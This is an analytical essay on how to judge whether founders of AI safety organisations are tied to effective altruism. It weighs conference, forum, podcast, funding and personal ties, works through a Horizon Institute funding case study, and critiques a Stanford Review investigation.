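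The team approved 84 per cent of 3,460 applications in 2024, compared with 68 per cent of 1,414 in 2019. It suspects that the rate rose partly because in 2024 it began to give less weight to knowledge of EA when applicants had a lot of work experience. It also sometimes admits people who are new to EA but have scarce expertise, or access to money or influence, so an established AI researcher could easily qualify. The team says its decisions are not meant as "global claims" about anyone's relationship to EA.

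The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* puts EA Global attendance at 2,943 different people in 2025, up from 2,294 the year before. The London conference that June drew 1,596 people, the most at any EA Global until then, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). EAGx conferences, which have separate and generally broader admission standards, drew 3,238 people in 2025. An analyst who reads "spoke at an EA conference" in a founder's biography should check which series it was.

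The public rarely learns who attended these conferences, because participants find one another through a networking app and outsiders hear of a visit only if somebody mentions it. MIT FutureTech (2026), a university research group, published the names of eight staff who went to London in May 2026. They met people from EA organisations such as Rethink Priorities, and also from the World Bank and Britain's AI Safety Institute. The conference was an obvious place for a group that studies the economics of AI to look for collaborators and funders. It would be rash to infer anything about the eight people's moral views from their attendance, or to assume that rival groups have no links to EA because they published no such notice.

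A forum post about the 2016 conference gives a clearer example of a false positive. The writer, who worked in the arts, asked contacts at charitable foundations whether they were going, and none were. One who had attended in 2015 explained, "I think we all decided one year was enough". An analyst using the 2015 attendee list would count that person as linked to EA, even though attending seems to have put them off.

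The test also misses committed people. *Case Study of EA Global Rejection + Criticisms/Solutions* is a first-person account by someone who had devoted much of their life to EA principles since 2010 and kept getting rejected. The test is likely to miss people who take ordinary jobs and donate part of their pay, too. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* calls them historically the lifeblood of EA, but adds that EA Global is mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. A founder who spent her twenties earning and donating, and only then moved into AI safety, may never have had a reason to attend.

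Speaking at a conference is much better documented than attending one, because the organisers publish the programme and put talks on YouTube, often with the speaker's job title and the date. Some speakers are plainly insiders, such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill at the 2025 London conference. But organisers also invite people for their expertise or fame. Elon Musk sat on a panel about AI at EA Global in 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI. Counting every speaker as an effective altruist would include Musk, and very few people on either side of the argument would want that.

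An analyst should watch a conference talk before counting it as evidence of a link. A founder who argues that AI deserves more money than malaria is engaging with effective altruism's central question, but one who presents a method for testing language models might have given the same talk at any machine learning conference. Repeated appearances over several years are better evidence than one, because a founder who dislikes the community can decline later invitations.

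### Accounts on the EA Forum

A forum account is free and takes a few minutes to open. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, 11,419 users logged in during 2025. Only 1,798 users, fewer than one for every six who logged in, read at least 20 posts that year and also wrote a post or comment. Analysts can therefore infer very little about how involved someone is just from the fact that they have an account.

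An account also does not always correspond to one person. Organisations use accounts to announce projects and vacancies. Lizka explains in *Guide to norms on the Forum* that people may write under pseudonyms and have more than one account, and that nobody may reveal the real name of a user who wants to stay anonymous. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a user such as burner2, who accused Anthropic of hiding its ties to EA, is an AI safety founder.

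A founder's name can appear on the forum without the founder doing anything there. *Link-posting is an act of community service* encourages users to share good work from elsewhere. Users may post a link and a summary without asking the work's author, but they need permission to post the full text. Forum staff have reposted Coefficient Giving's newsletter on farm animal welfare, with a note that its author might not see the comments. A post's main author can also add co-authors, and the post then appears on their profiles.

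EA Forum accounts are also hard to interpret when they belong to rationalists, because established LessWrong users can publish a post on both sites by choosing an option in the editor. So a researcher who writes for LessWrong and wants a few more readers can accumulate a long list of EA Forum posts without ever writing about effective altruism.

In its guide, the forum asks people advertising jobs to make their connection to effective altruism clear, and suggests that they argue for the impact of the work. A founder who follows this advice will describe the organisation in EA terms, so the advertisement is some evidence that the founder is familiar with EA ideas, but weaker evidence that they believe in them.

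Given all this, a yes-or-no column for "has a forum account" throws away most of the useful information. An analyst could grade the record instead:

| Grade | What the founder has on the forum | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No record | No account in their name, or only work that other people shared | No conclusion either way |
| 1. Account holder | An account, but no writing | Some curiosity at some time |
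| 2. Announcer | Launch notices, job advertisements or work written for another site | A wish to reach EA readers |
| 3. Participant | A few posts or comments written for the forum | Taking part in the discussion at that time |
| 4. Regular author | Ten or more posts or comments over at least two years, some of them about EA itself | Sustained involvement |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and another analyst might prefer five posts or twenty. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before looking anyone up and grading the founder's record as it stood when they started the organisation. Posts from an organisation's account should count only towards a claim about the organisation.

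Even a regular author can be a false positive. After openly leaving EA, Holly Elmore argued on the forum about what it had become, and a grade based on how much she wrote would rise with every criticism she posted. The false negatives include founders who use pseudonyms, read the site regularly without logging in, or have deleted their accounts. Reading the posts corrects the false positives, since a critic's position is usually obvious within a paragraph or two, but it doesn't help analysts find the false negatives.

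### Four kinds of tie to 80,000 Hours

A writer who links a founder to 80,000 Hours may be referring to very different ties, such as appearing on its podcast, taking its careers advice, running an organisation listed on its job board, or working there.

The podcast's hosts invite experts on subjects the hosts find interesting. They have talked to Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, about nuclear war planning, and to Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, about how gullible people are. Neither has any other well-known tie to effective altruism. If appearing on the podcast made someone EA-linked, both would count, as would many economists, biologists and civil servants.

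Founders of AI safety organisations are obvious guests because the podcasts cover AI so heavily, so an interview mostly shows that a founder had become worth interviewing. The guest's answers are far more informative, since conversations often run two or three hours and hosts like to ask how people came to their work. If a founder credits an EA student group, an analyst can quote that as evidence of a link. It is evidence against a link if the founder describes twenty years in government and has to ask what "longtermism" means.

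80,000 Hours also gives free one-to-one career advice, but unlike a podcast appearance, this is usually known only to the adviser and the advisee. It may be the most revealing contact for a claim about who founded the field, because it can come when somebody decides to work on AI safety. Dan Hendrycks's reported participation in the programme is known only because he became prominent enough for people to ask about his past. If a less famous founder changed careers after a single call and never appeared on the podcast, no search will find the link, and the result will be a false negative.

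The 80,000 Hours job board concerns organisations, not the people who run them. Staff pick jobs they think could do a lot of good or build useful skills, which have included some in government and at large AI companies. An employer does not have to hold EA views to appear there. A listing shows what 80,000 Hours thinks of the job, and may be the only connection between the two organisations.

Working for an effective altruism organization is a much stronger tie than giving a podcast interview. An employee applies for the job, spends years among people who care about the same ideas, and usually lists the job on a public CV. Analysts should record it with other past jobs, never in the same column as podcast interviews.

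### Cost and visibility

A trace is better evidence of commitment when it requires more of the person, because people without the commitment have less reason to bother. Traces that are easy to find are more useful to researchers, but most of the easiest to find required little of the person.

| Trace, from most to least costly | Cost to the person | Visibility to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 10% Pledge | A tenth of income until retirement | Good, though the list has gaps |
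| EA Global | An application, travel and a weekend | Poor for attending, very good for speaking |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | An afternoon, repaid in publicity | Excellent |
| EA Forum account | A few minutes | Good under a real name, none under a pseudonym |

A podcast interview is the most visible of these signals, followed by a forum account under a real name, a name on the pledge list, and attendance at EA Global. Giving a conference talk, however, is nearly as visible as a podcast interview. The table lists these signals as taking little effort, but writing regularly on the forum can take hundreds of hours.

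Interviews and talks also depend on invitations, which go to people who are already well known. A founder whose organisation succeeds will receive more of them, whatever her views on effective altruism. Researchers and journalists will also search her past more thoroughly, and find old comments and blog posts that nobody would look for if she ran a three-person nonprofit.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical field of 100 founders, 20 are prominent and 80 are not, and exactly half of each group have a real tie to EA. Public traces suggest a tie for 9 of the 10 prominent founders who have one, but also for 4 of the 10 who don't, because those 4 once gave an invited talk or interview. Among the less prominent founders, traces suggest a tie for only 12 of the 40 who have one and 1 of the 40 who don't.

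An analyst would then count 13 of the 20 prominent founders as linked (65 per cent) and 13 of the remaining 80 (16 per cent), or 26 per cent of the whole field, although the true figure was 50 per cent in both groups. A journalist who looked only at famous founders would conclude that EA dominated the field, while someone who checked all 100 would conclude that it was a minority influence.

Counting only traces from before the founding date removes many of the false positives, because most invitations come later. Founders with no public trace are harder to classify. In this example there are 74 of them, and 29 have a tie to effective altruism. Recording all 74 as "not linked" would be wrong for more than a third of them, so "no trace found" is the more accurate entry.

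## Funding from effective altruist donors

A founder who has never taken a pledge or opened a forum account may still have started an organisation with an effective altruist's money. Grants are useful evidence because donors and charities have to report many of them, usually with an amount and a date. Journalists who call an organisation "EA-linked" often look first at who funded it.

The reasoning from money to membership usually has three steps:

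1. The donor is part of effective altruism.
2. The donor picks grantees who share its aims.
3. So the grantee, and whoever founded it, is linked to effective altruism.

As with Ingrid Vale, a grant from an EA institution is itself a tie to that institution. The donor's reasons matter when someone concludes from the grant that the founder is an effective altruist or thinks like one. Many readers will draw that conclusion from a headline about effective altruist money.

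### Which donors belong to the movement

Coefficient Giving does not present itself as an effective altruist organisation. Neither its November 2025 essay announcing its new name nor *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) mentions effective altruism. It gave practical reasons for dropping the name "Open Philanthropy". Outsiders confused it with better-known organisations or thought it was the same as Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. "Open" had also referred to its practice of publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which staff gave up as the organisation grew. Sceptics may suspect that it also wanted to drop a name the press associated with effective altruism, and neither piece rules that out.

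Coefficient Giving has changed its name but kept much the same methods. It still aims to help others as much as it can with its resources, and it still chooses causes that are important, neglected and tractable, which is close to MacAskill's account of effective altruism in practice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community itself among the causes Coefficient Giving has funded, and the funder's staff told forum readers that its relationship with the community would not change. Analysts can therefore reasonably keep treating it as an EA funder, as long as they make clear that the label is their own.

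The reorganisation makes its newer grants harder to interpret. Several donors can now pay into each of its funds, so a grant may include money from people with no interest in effective altruism. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Most of this outside money has gone to global health, according to the Chronicle, so this is not yet much of a problem for AI safety. Each fund also now displays its own featured grants, replacing a single central database, so an organisation's absence from the website is weaker evidence than before that it received no grant.

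Jaan Tallinn, who funds grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is harder to classify. *Effective altruism movement*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists him with Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and "various EA organizations" among Anthropic's original investors. The list doesn't establish whether he belongs to the movement or only invested alongside it. His giving would suit an effective altruist, but it would equally suit a rationalist who fears extinction and has never weighed AI against other causes, such as malaria.

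A LessWrong user who compiled a history of the field in 2026 recorded $764 million in individual grants and government programmes. Open Philanthropy accounts for 23 per cent of that. If analysts also count Tallinn as an effective altruist donor, adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund and his direct gifts nearly doubles the share of "EA money", to 43 per cent.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name the investor Peter Thiel as the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he became the first investor in DeepMind. They trace the culture of AI-risk philanthropy to transhumanism and rationalism as well as effective altruism. A large gift to AI safety could come from any of these movements, so an analyst needs other evidence about the donor before calling it EA money.

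### Whether a grant implies agreement

Open Philanthropy has often funded work that people can do without sympathizing with effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University Policy Fellowship 2021*, it gave Georgetown University $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. It also gave the company Virtue AI $30,000 for research prizes at a 2024 competition. A children's hospital research institute received $563,248 from Open Philanthropy to improve an algorithm that diagnoses rheumatic heart disease from ultrasound, and a cardiologist could accept that money without having heard of effective altruism.

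Larger grants can show more trust in a particular person. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, with both grants to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. *Politico*, which reported the grants in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), called Matheny a luminary of the effective altruist community. The grants are some evidence about Matheny, but not about the people who founded RAND in the 1940s.

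Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told *Politico* that its grantees in AI policy included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Levine was answering an accusation that the funder had built a network to spread those concerns, so he had a reason to stress disagreement. The variety of grants partly supports him. A grantee in AI safety has at least agreed to work on a problem the donor cares about, but agreement about a problem is weak evidence that someone belongs to effective altruism, as with the *Politico* poll on fears of AI.

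Critics sometimes look at whether a grantee's work after receiving a grant agrees with the funder's views. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that The Argument, a centre-left news outlet, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, and lists articles critical of AI companies that the outlet published afterwards. Those articles had little to do with the grant's stated purpose, and many outlets without such a grant have published similar ones. To show that the grant influenced the coverage, a reporter would need to compare the articles with the same writers' earlier work or with what similar outlets published at the time.

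Even a clear change after a grant would only be evidence of influence, so analysts need evidence of what a founder believed before the grant to make a claim about who founded the field.

### Four versions of the funding criterion

"Funded by effective altruists" can mean at least four things:

- **Any grant ever.** An EA donor has given the organisation money at some time, for any purpose.
- **Seed funding.** An EA donor supplied the money the organisation started with.
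- **Majority of the budget.** EA donors supplied more than half of its income over a stated period.
- **Dependence.** The organisation would close without EA donors.

The broadest rule, and the easiest to apply, counts any grant from an effective altruist donor as a link. It links OpenAI to effective altruism because Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. OpenAI was then two years old, so the grant was not seed funding. The rule also has no time limit, so an organisation that accepted one small grant would still count as linked thirty years later.

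Seed funding is better evidence about founders than later grants are, because it dates from when the organisation was starting. However, new organisations take money from whoever offers it, and AI safety has so few early funders that a founder who disliked effective altruism might have applied to an EA one anyway.

Getting most of its budget from one donor indicates that an organisation has a closer relationship with that donor, but this is still a relationship between organisations. The Center for AI Safety would have met this majority-funding test in 2023, regardless of Dan Hendrycks's views on effective altruism.

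Many people want to know whether an organisation would exist without effective altruism. Dependence on effective altruist donors is the closest measure of this, but also the hardest to establish, because nobody can look up what other donors would have done. An organisation that gets 80 per cent of its income from one donor may be able to find others to replace that donor, while another may not survive losing 30 per cent of its income.

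### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that trains technical experts, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays for them to work in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. Remco Zwetsloot is its co-founder and executive director. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon, and that more than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

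The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reported that the nonprofit received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy, $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money for wealthy technology donors. The records support the article's main conclusion but not every detail.

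The $2.9 million was for a fellowship that Open Philanthropy was then running under its own name, so it was not really Horizon's. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the award of $2,869,940 to January 2022. The fifteen fellows' hosts included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The money went to fellows, running costs and some of the host organisations, so anyone who treats every host as a grantee is guessing.

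Horizon's own seed money was much larger. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of donations drawn from tax filings, records $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The total of $11,937,990 equals the income Horizon reported for 2022, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on Horizon's tax returns.

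The public version of Horizon's return leaves out donors' names, but its figures confirm the match. US charities of this kind report the "excess" from large donors, which is the part of each donor's gifts above 2 per cent of the charity's total support. Horizon reported an excess of $11,599,230. Adding back 2 per cent of its total support, $238,760, gives $11,837,990, the exact amount of Good Ventures' gift. Horizon also held $11.8 million in cash at the end of 2022, so the gift almost certainly arrived before the year the Examiner gave for it.

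The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's contribution doesn't fit these accounts. Grantable lists $6.5 million from it in 2022, when the other two gifts already make up all of Horizon's income. Horizon couldn't have recorded the whole sum in 2023 either, because its total income that year was $4.4 million. An analyst should leave that entry out until somebody can explain it.

Whether EA donors supplied most of Horizon's income depends on the years chosen:

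| Period | Horizon's income | Known share from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | 100% |
| 2022–2023 | $16.3 million | 73% |
| 2022–2024 | $29.4 million | 41% |
| 2024 alone | $13.1 million | None |

These shares are minimums because the filings don't identify every donor. In 2024 about 86 per cent of Horizon's income came through three charities that manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose holders recommend where the money should go. The filings name the charities but not the account holders, so some, all or none of them may be effective altruists. Some of Horizon's smaller donors are easier to identify. Giving What We Can's American arm gave $104,741 that year, and the Packard Foundation gave $75,000.

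Horizon's dependence on Open Philanthropy also changed quickly. Horizon had no other recorded income in 2022, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that Open Philanthropy incubated the project because he had no experience running a nonprofit and no charity of his own. By the end of 2024 Horizon had $19.9 million in net assets, enough for nearly four years at that year's rate of spending. Without the two founding gifts it would still have had about $8 million if its other donors had given the same amounts, though they might not have supported an organisation that Open Philanthropy hadn't already launched.

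| Version of the criterion | Horizon in 2022 | Horizon at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any grant ever | Linked | Linked |
| Seed funding | Linked | Linked |
| Majority of the year's income | Linked | Cannot tell |
| Dependence | Probably linked | Not linked |

Effective altruist money started Horizon, and Horizon could now survive without it, but neither fact establishes what Zwetsloot believes. He told the Chronicle that he became convinced during a doctorate in political science that AI might have a big impact on society. He worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While hiring there, he found that technical experts struggled to enter policy work, and he said this led to the fellowship. He got to know Open Philanthropy because it was CSET's main funder.

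The Examiner treats Zwetsloot's time at CSET as another tie to effective altruism. It notes that his senior director for programmes had also worked there, and that Matheny, who founded CSET, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. But much of CSET's own connection to the movement is financial. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. An analyst who counts the CSET jobs as separate evidence may therefore be applying the funding criterion twice.

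The *Examiner* and *Politico* reports are not fully independent. The *Examiner* quotes *Politico*'s description of Matheny as a "luminary in the effective altruist community". Both articles also carry the same quotation from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who objected to fellows working on issues in which their funder has an interest. His objection concerns conflicts of interest and doesn't depend on whether anyone at Horizon has ties to effective altruism.

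### What Horizon and its donors replied

Levine said Horizon's staff began as consultants to Open Philanthropy and that, even then, the funder played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said the programme did not exist to pursue particular policies and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He didn't tell *Politico* how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. A month later he told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. By then, Horizon's other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

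*Politico* also found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that complicates the denial of screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This is better evidence about selection than the size of any grant, because it describes what the organisers were looking for. It suggests that they wanted people interested in the donor's subjects but did not require them to agree with the donor.

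By 2025 the Examiner had counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon said its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum".

People in the AI safety community have made almost the opposite complaint to *Politico*'s. In *Samin's Shortform*, Samin warned that many people had not realised that "Horizon people are not x-risk-pilled", meaning that they are not convinced of the danger of human extinction. He later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of them. One reply pointed out that Horizon had never claimed to be convinced of this danger and that some of its fellows were. Another reply, in the LessWrong discussion *Horizon Institute for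 Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, described a deliberate mix of people worried about extinction and people who want technology policy to go well.

People deciding whether to donate to the Horizon Institute for Public Service disagreed about it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* makes a case for the organisation, and several respected researchers had recommended it, but a forum user who reviewed Horizon put the chance that it was doing net harm at 55 per cent. If donors this close to the field can't agree on whether Horizon shares their aims, a reporter can't infer the answer from its tax returns. One sceptic on the forum also doubted that asking Horizon would help, since it would know which answer a worried donor wanted. When politicians ask, Horizon has an incentive to give the opposite answer.

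Horizon has since become a donor itself. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Anyone who counts Horizon as an EA donor and applies the any-grant rule again would have to link the association, which was founded in 1848, to effective altruism.

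### Who pays for AI safety now

For most of the field's history, these arguments concerned a handful of donors. The LessWrong history reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Of the $764 million it records, $415 million came from philanthropy, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a corporate fund. The largest government entries are the UK's AI Security Institute, at $159 million, and the UK research agency ARIA, at $74 million.

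The comparison probably overstates government funding relative to philanthropy. Some government entries are budgets announced for several years, such as Canada's C$50 million over five, while the philanthropic entries are mostly individual grants. The list also omits a lot of philanthropy. It itemises $177 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, but the funder's annual totals in the same history add up to about $305 million. Using the larger figure would raise philanthropy's total to about $543 million. Governments have clearly become major funders, but the year they overtook philanthropy is much less certain.

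Investors are a newer source of funding. The history counts about $268 million of venture equity in five start-ups, separately from the grants. Protect AI raised $108.5 million, HiddenLayer and Goodfire $50 million each, Gray Swan $40 million and Lakera $20 million. Most of these companies sell security for AI systems, and some analysts would not count them as AI safety organisations. Investors fund companies they think can make a profit, so their backing is usually no evidence of the founders' moral views.

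Government funding does not rule out a link either. *Politico* reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated the UK's efforts to regulate advanced AI. An effective altruist may have helped award a founder's British government grant, and no list of EA donors would show this.

An EA grant is stronger evidence of a link to effective altruism than it used to be, because founders who dislike the movement now have other funders to choose from. Effective altruists have the same choice, so the criterion also misses more of them. A hypothetical field of 100 founders, 50 of them effective altruists, shows why a grant is weak evidence when EA donors are almost the only source of money. If those donors fund 45 of the effective altruists and 40 of the others, 53 per cent of the 85 founders with EA grants are effective altruists, barely more than the 50 per cent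 in the whole field.

Now suppose that governments and investors also start funding founders, and EA donors fund only 35 of the effective altruists and 10 of the others. Of these 45 grantees, 78 per cent are effective altruists, so an EA grant is now much better evidence that a founder is one. But the number of effective altruists without an EA grant has risen from 5 to 15. An analyst who counted every founder with an EA grant as linked would report that the share of linked founders had fallen from 85 to 45 per cent, although half the founders were effective altruists throughout.

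## Jobs, personal relationships and chains of association

Founders do not necessarily get their ideas from their funders, so analysts also look at founders' past jobs, friends, housemates and spouses. A founder who worked for an EA organisation has a direct tie to the movement, while one whose friend worked there is linked only by a chain through another person. Journalists often report the two kinds of link side by side, although the founder chose the job and may have had no say in where the friend worked.

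### Past jobs and incubation

A job is good evidence of commitment to effective altruism when the work required an interest in it. Someone who wrote the movement's introductory essays had to understand its ideas and probably believed them, while an accountant in the same office needed only accounting skills.

The judgment also depends heavily on which of a founder's jobs the analyst mentions. Miles Brundage founded and runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of the most advanced AI systems. According to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank CNAS, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he led policy research at OpenAI. He also advises RAND and sits on a scientific panel for the EU's AI Act. A critic of effective altruism could mention only his Oxford job, while a critic of the AI industry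 could mention only OpenAI. The Oxford institute was close to effective altruism, but it opened in 2005, six years before the movement had a name. The fellowship is therefore better evidence that Brundage cared about humanity's long-term future than about comparing charities.

Incubation usually involves more than a grant, because the incubator helps to create the organisation and may employ the founder during that time. Seb Farquhar joined the Centre for Effective Altruism to set up the Global Priorities Project, according to *Seb Farquhar*, a profile on the movement's website. He had already been on the founding team of 80,000 Hours and had written what the profile calls the first statement of what effective altruism was. That earlier work is good evidence of his own convictions, so analysts don't have to infer them from the incubation. Remco Zwetsloot's convictions are harder to judge,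 since he gave a practical reason for letting Open Philanthropy incubate the Horizon Institute. Both organisations still have EA origins, because an EA institution helped to create each of them.

### Homes, marriages and friendships

In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), an email exchange with the writer Jason Crawford, the magazine editor Clara Collier mentions sharing an office with "something like half of the Berkeley AI safety community". She also calls herself an altruist and, roughly, a utilitarian. An analyst can't infer that her officemates are too, because they may have chosen the office for its cheap rent or a short commute. The same applies to shared houses, where people have years to pick up one another's ideas but can hear an argument every night and still think it is wrong.

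A marriage is easier to document than a friendship, and it matters more to a reporter investigating conflicts of interest because couples usually share money. But it is weak evidence of what either person believes, as the argument over Daniela Amodei's wedding website showed.

Friendships rarely leave a record, and many begin because two people already work in the same field. A photograph of two founders at a party in 2025 does not help explain why one of them started an organisation in 2021.

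### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), which relies on many of these ties. Wang argues that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown in AI development. Part of the case concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed that July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Wang connects Encode AI to effective altruism through its donors, and Guidelight through its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

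| Person | Link that Wang gives | Route to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Hedley | EA Forum account since 2015 | Direct |
| Hedley | Talk at EA Global in 2016 | Direct |
| Hedley | Director at Longview Philanthropy, 2024–2025 | Through FTX's grant to Longview |
| Hedley | Senior adviser at the Forecasting Research Institute | Through its forum account and Coefficient Giving's money |
| Adler | Work at the Roots of Progress Institute | Through its founder, Jason Crawford |
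| Adler | Donation to the Jobs and Democracy PAC | Through Public First and Anthropic |

The evidence on Hedley is stronger than Wang suggests. Outsiders sometimes speak at EA Global, but Hedley, who then called himself Michael Page, spoke as an insider. He described the movement's website as something "we launched a few days ago", referred to colleagues who were planning an effective altruism institute at Oxford, and invited people who wanted to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism to email him. This implies that he worked for the Centre, which would be a much closer tie than giving a talk.

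Wang appears to have identified the right person despite the change of name, because the careers listed under the two names match. CSET's profile of Michael Page and The Org's *Page Hedley* both list a Cornell law degree, a job advising OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a fellowship at CSET, the Georgetown think tank.

The Org lists Hedley as AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy from April 2024 to April 2025. Longview advises large donors, and many of its senior staff have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. According to an advertisement for the post, *AI Programme Director*, the job involves setting priorities for a programme that expected to direct tens of millions of dollars in 2025. Longview would be unlikely to give that job to someone who rejected its approach to giving.

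The FTX grant to Longview adds nothing to the case for linking Hedley to effective altruism. Fortune (2022) put the grant at $15 million and Wang put it at $17.9 million, but the amount hardly matters for Hedley, who joined Longview seventeen months after Fortune's November 2022 report. Open Philanthropy's £900,000 grant towards Longview's running costs in 2023 is closer to the time Hedley joined. According to the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, Justin Rockefeller has also helped to pay those costs, yet nobody would describe Hedley as linked to Rockefeller on that basis.

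Wang is right that Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, as Lawfare's *Page Hedley* confirms, but Hedley has been more than an adviser. When the institute introduced itself on the EA Forum, it named him, as Michael Page, in a core team of six, and The Org lists him as its chief executive from December 2022. Wang also writes that Coefficient Giving supplies most of the institute's money. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records two grants worth $6.3 million over three years. These grants make Coefficient Giving a major donor, but whether it supplied most of the money depends on the institute's other income. Whatever its share, someone could join the institute out of an interest in forecasting rather than effective altruism.

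Wang leaves out the parts of Hedley's career unrelated to EA. Before he worked on AI, Hedley clerked for a federal appeals judge, practised at the law firm Williams & Connolly and litigated for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. He later co-wrote *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure. A lawyer with this history might support restraints on AI companies whatever he thought about charity. Together, Hedley's EA jobs justify saying that he has had direct ties to the movement for about a decade, but they don't establish that he considers himself an effective altruist now.

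Adler's links are much weaker. Wang writes that Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes scientific and economic progress, but the institute's *Steven Adler* presents him as a fellow. In 2025 the institute chose him as one of 31 writers, from more than 400 applicants, for a programme that helps people build blogs. The others included a professor of crop science, a trainee lawyer who writes about railways and a junior fellow at the Ayn Rand Institute. Rand condemned altruism, so a rule that links every Roots of Progress fellow to effective altruism would probably misclassify the junior fellow from the Ayn Rand Institute.

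Wang's chain depends on calling the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, an effective altruist. Crawford told Collier in 2024, "I am neither a utilitarian nor an altruist", and described his view as a kind of enlightened egoism. He rejected the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would save a drowning child must make similar sacrifices for the distant poor. In a reply on the progress movement's forum, shown on the page *All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies*, Crawford recalled knowing "nothing about EA" when he became interested in progress.

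Crawford's politics also fit badly with a campaign to slow AI down. He wants developers to test their models thoroughly before release, but he opposes licences for training runs and any new agency to approve models. He warned effective altruists that they risked becoming "neo-Luddites" in practice.

A funding criterion would nevertheless count Crawford as linked to EA. In *AMA*, Crawford (2020) said that his work had received grants from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, as well as from Emergent Ventures, which is not an EA funder. Wang could accurately have written that EA donors had paid for some of Crawford's work, but that would be a fact about Crawford, not Adler, and from five years before Adler's fellowship.

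Adler's donation to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political fundraising committee, would link him to effective altruism through an even longer chain. According to Wang, most of the committee's money comes from Public First, whose main funder is Anthropic. The chain reaches effective altruism only if Anthropic counts as part of the movement. Adler gave money to the committee and received none from it, so the donation suggests only that he and Anthropic wanted some of the same political results.

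Adler does have direct ties to AI safety. He spent four years at OpenAI, where he led a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. MATS's *Steven Adler* also lists him as a researcher associated with its training programme. This work is enough to explain why he would start an organisation like Guidelight.

Neither Hedley nor Adler appears to have replied publicly to the investigation. Crawford's statements all predate it, so they were not replies to Wang.

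### How far two steps reach

Analysts can extend a chain of association by adding steps. In 2020 Crawford was a part-time adviser to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global development, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund later pledged the site $7.5 million. Adler is therefore four steps from the fund, through a blogging programme, its founder Crawford, and Our World in Data.

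Even a two-step chain of acquaintances can link a founder to most of a small field. Suppose everyone in AI safety knows 30 others in it, and their circles do not overlap. A founder reaches 30 people in one step. Each of them knows 29 people besides the founder, so the second step adds 30 × 29 = 870, for a total of 900. By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, so an analyst could link any founder to roughly four-fifths of the field.

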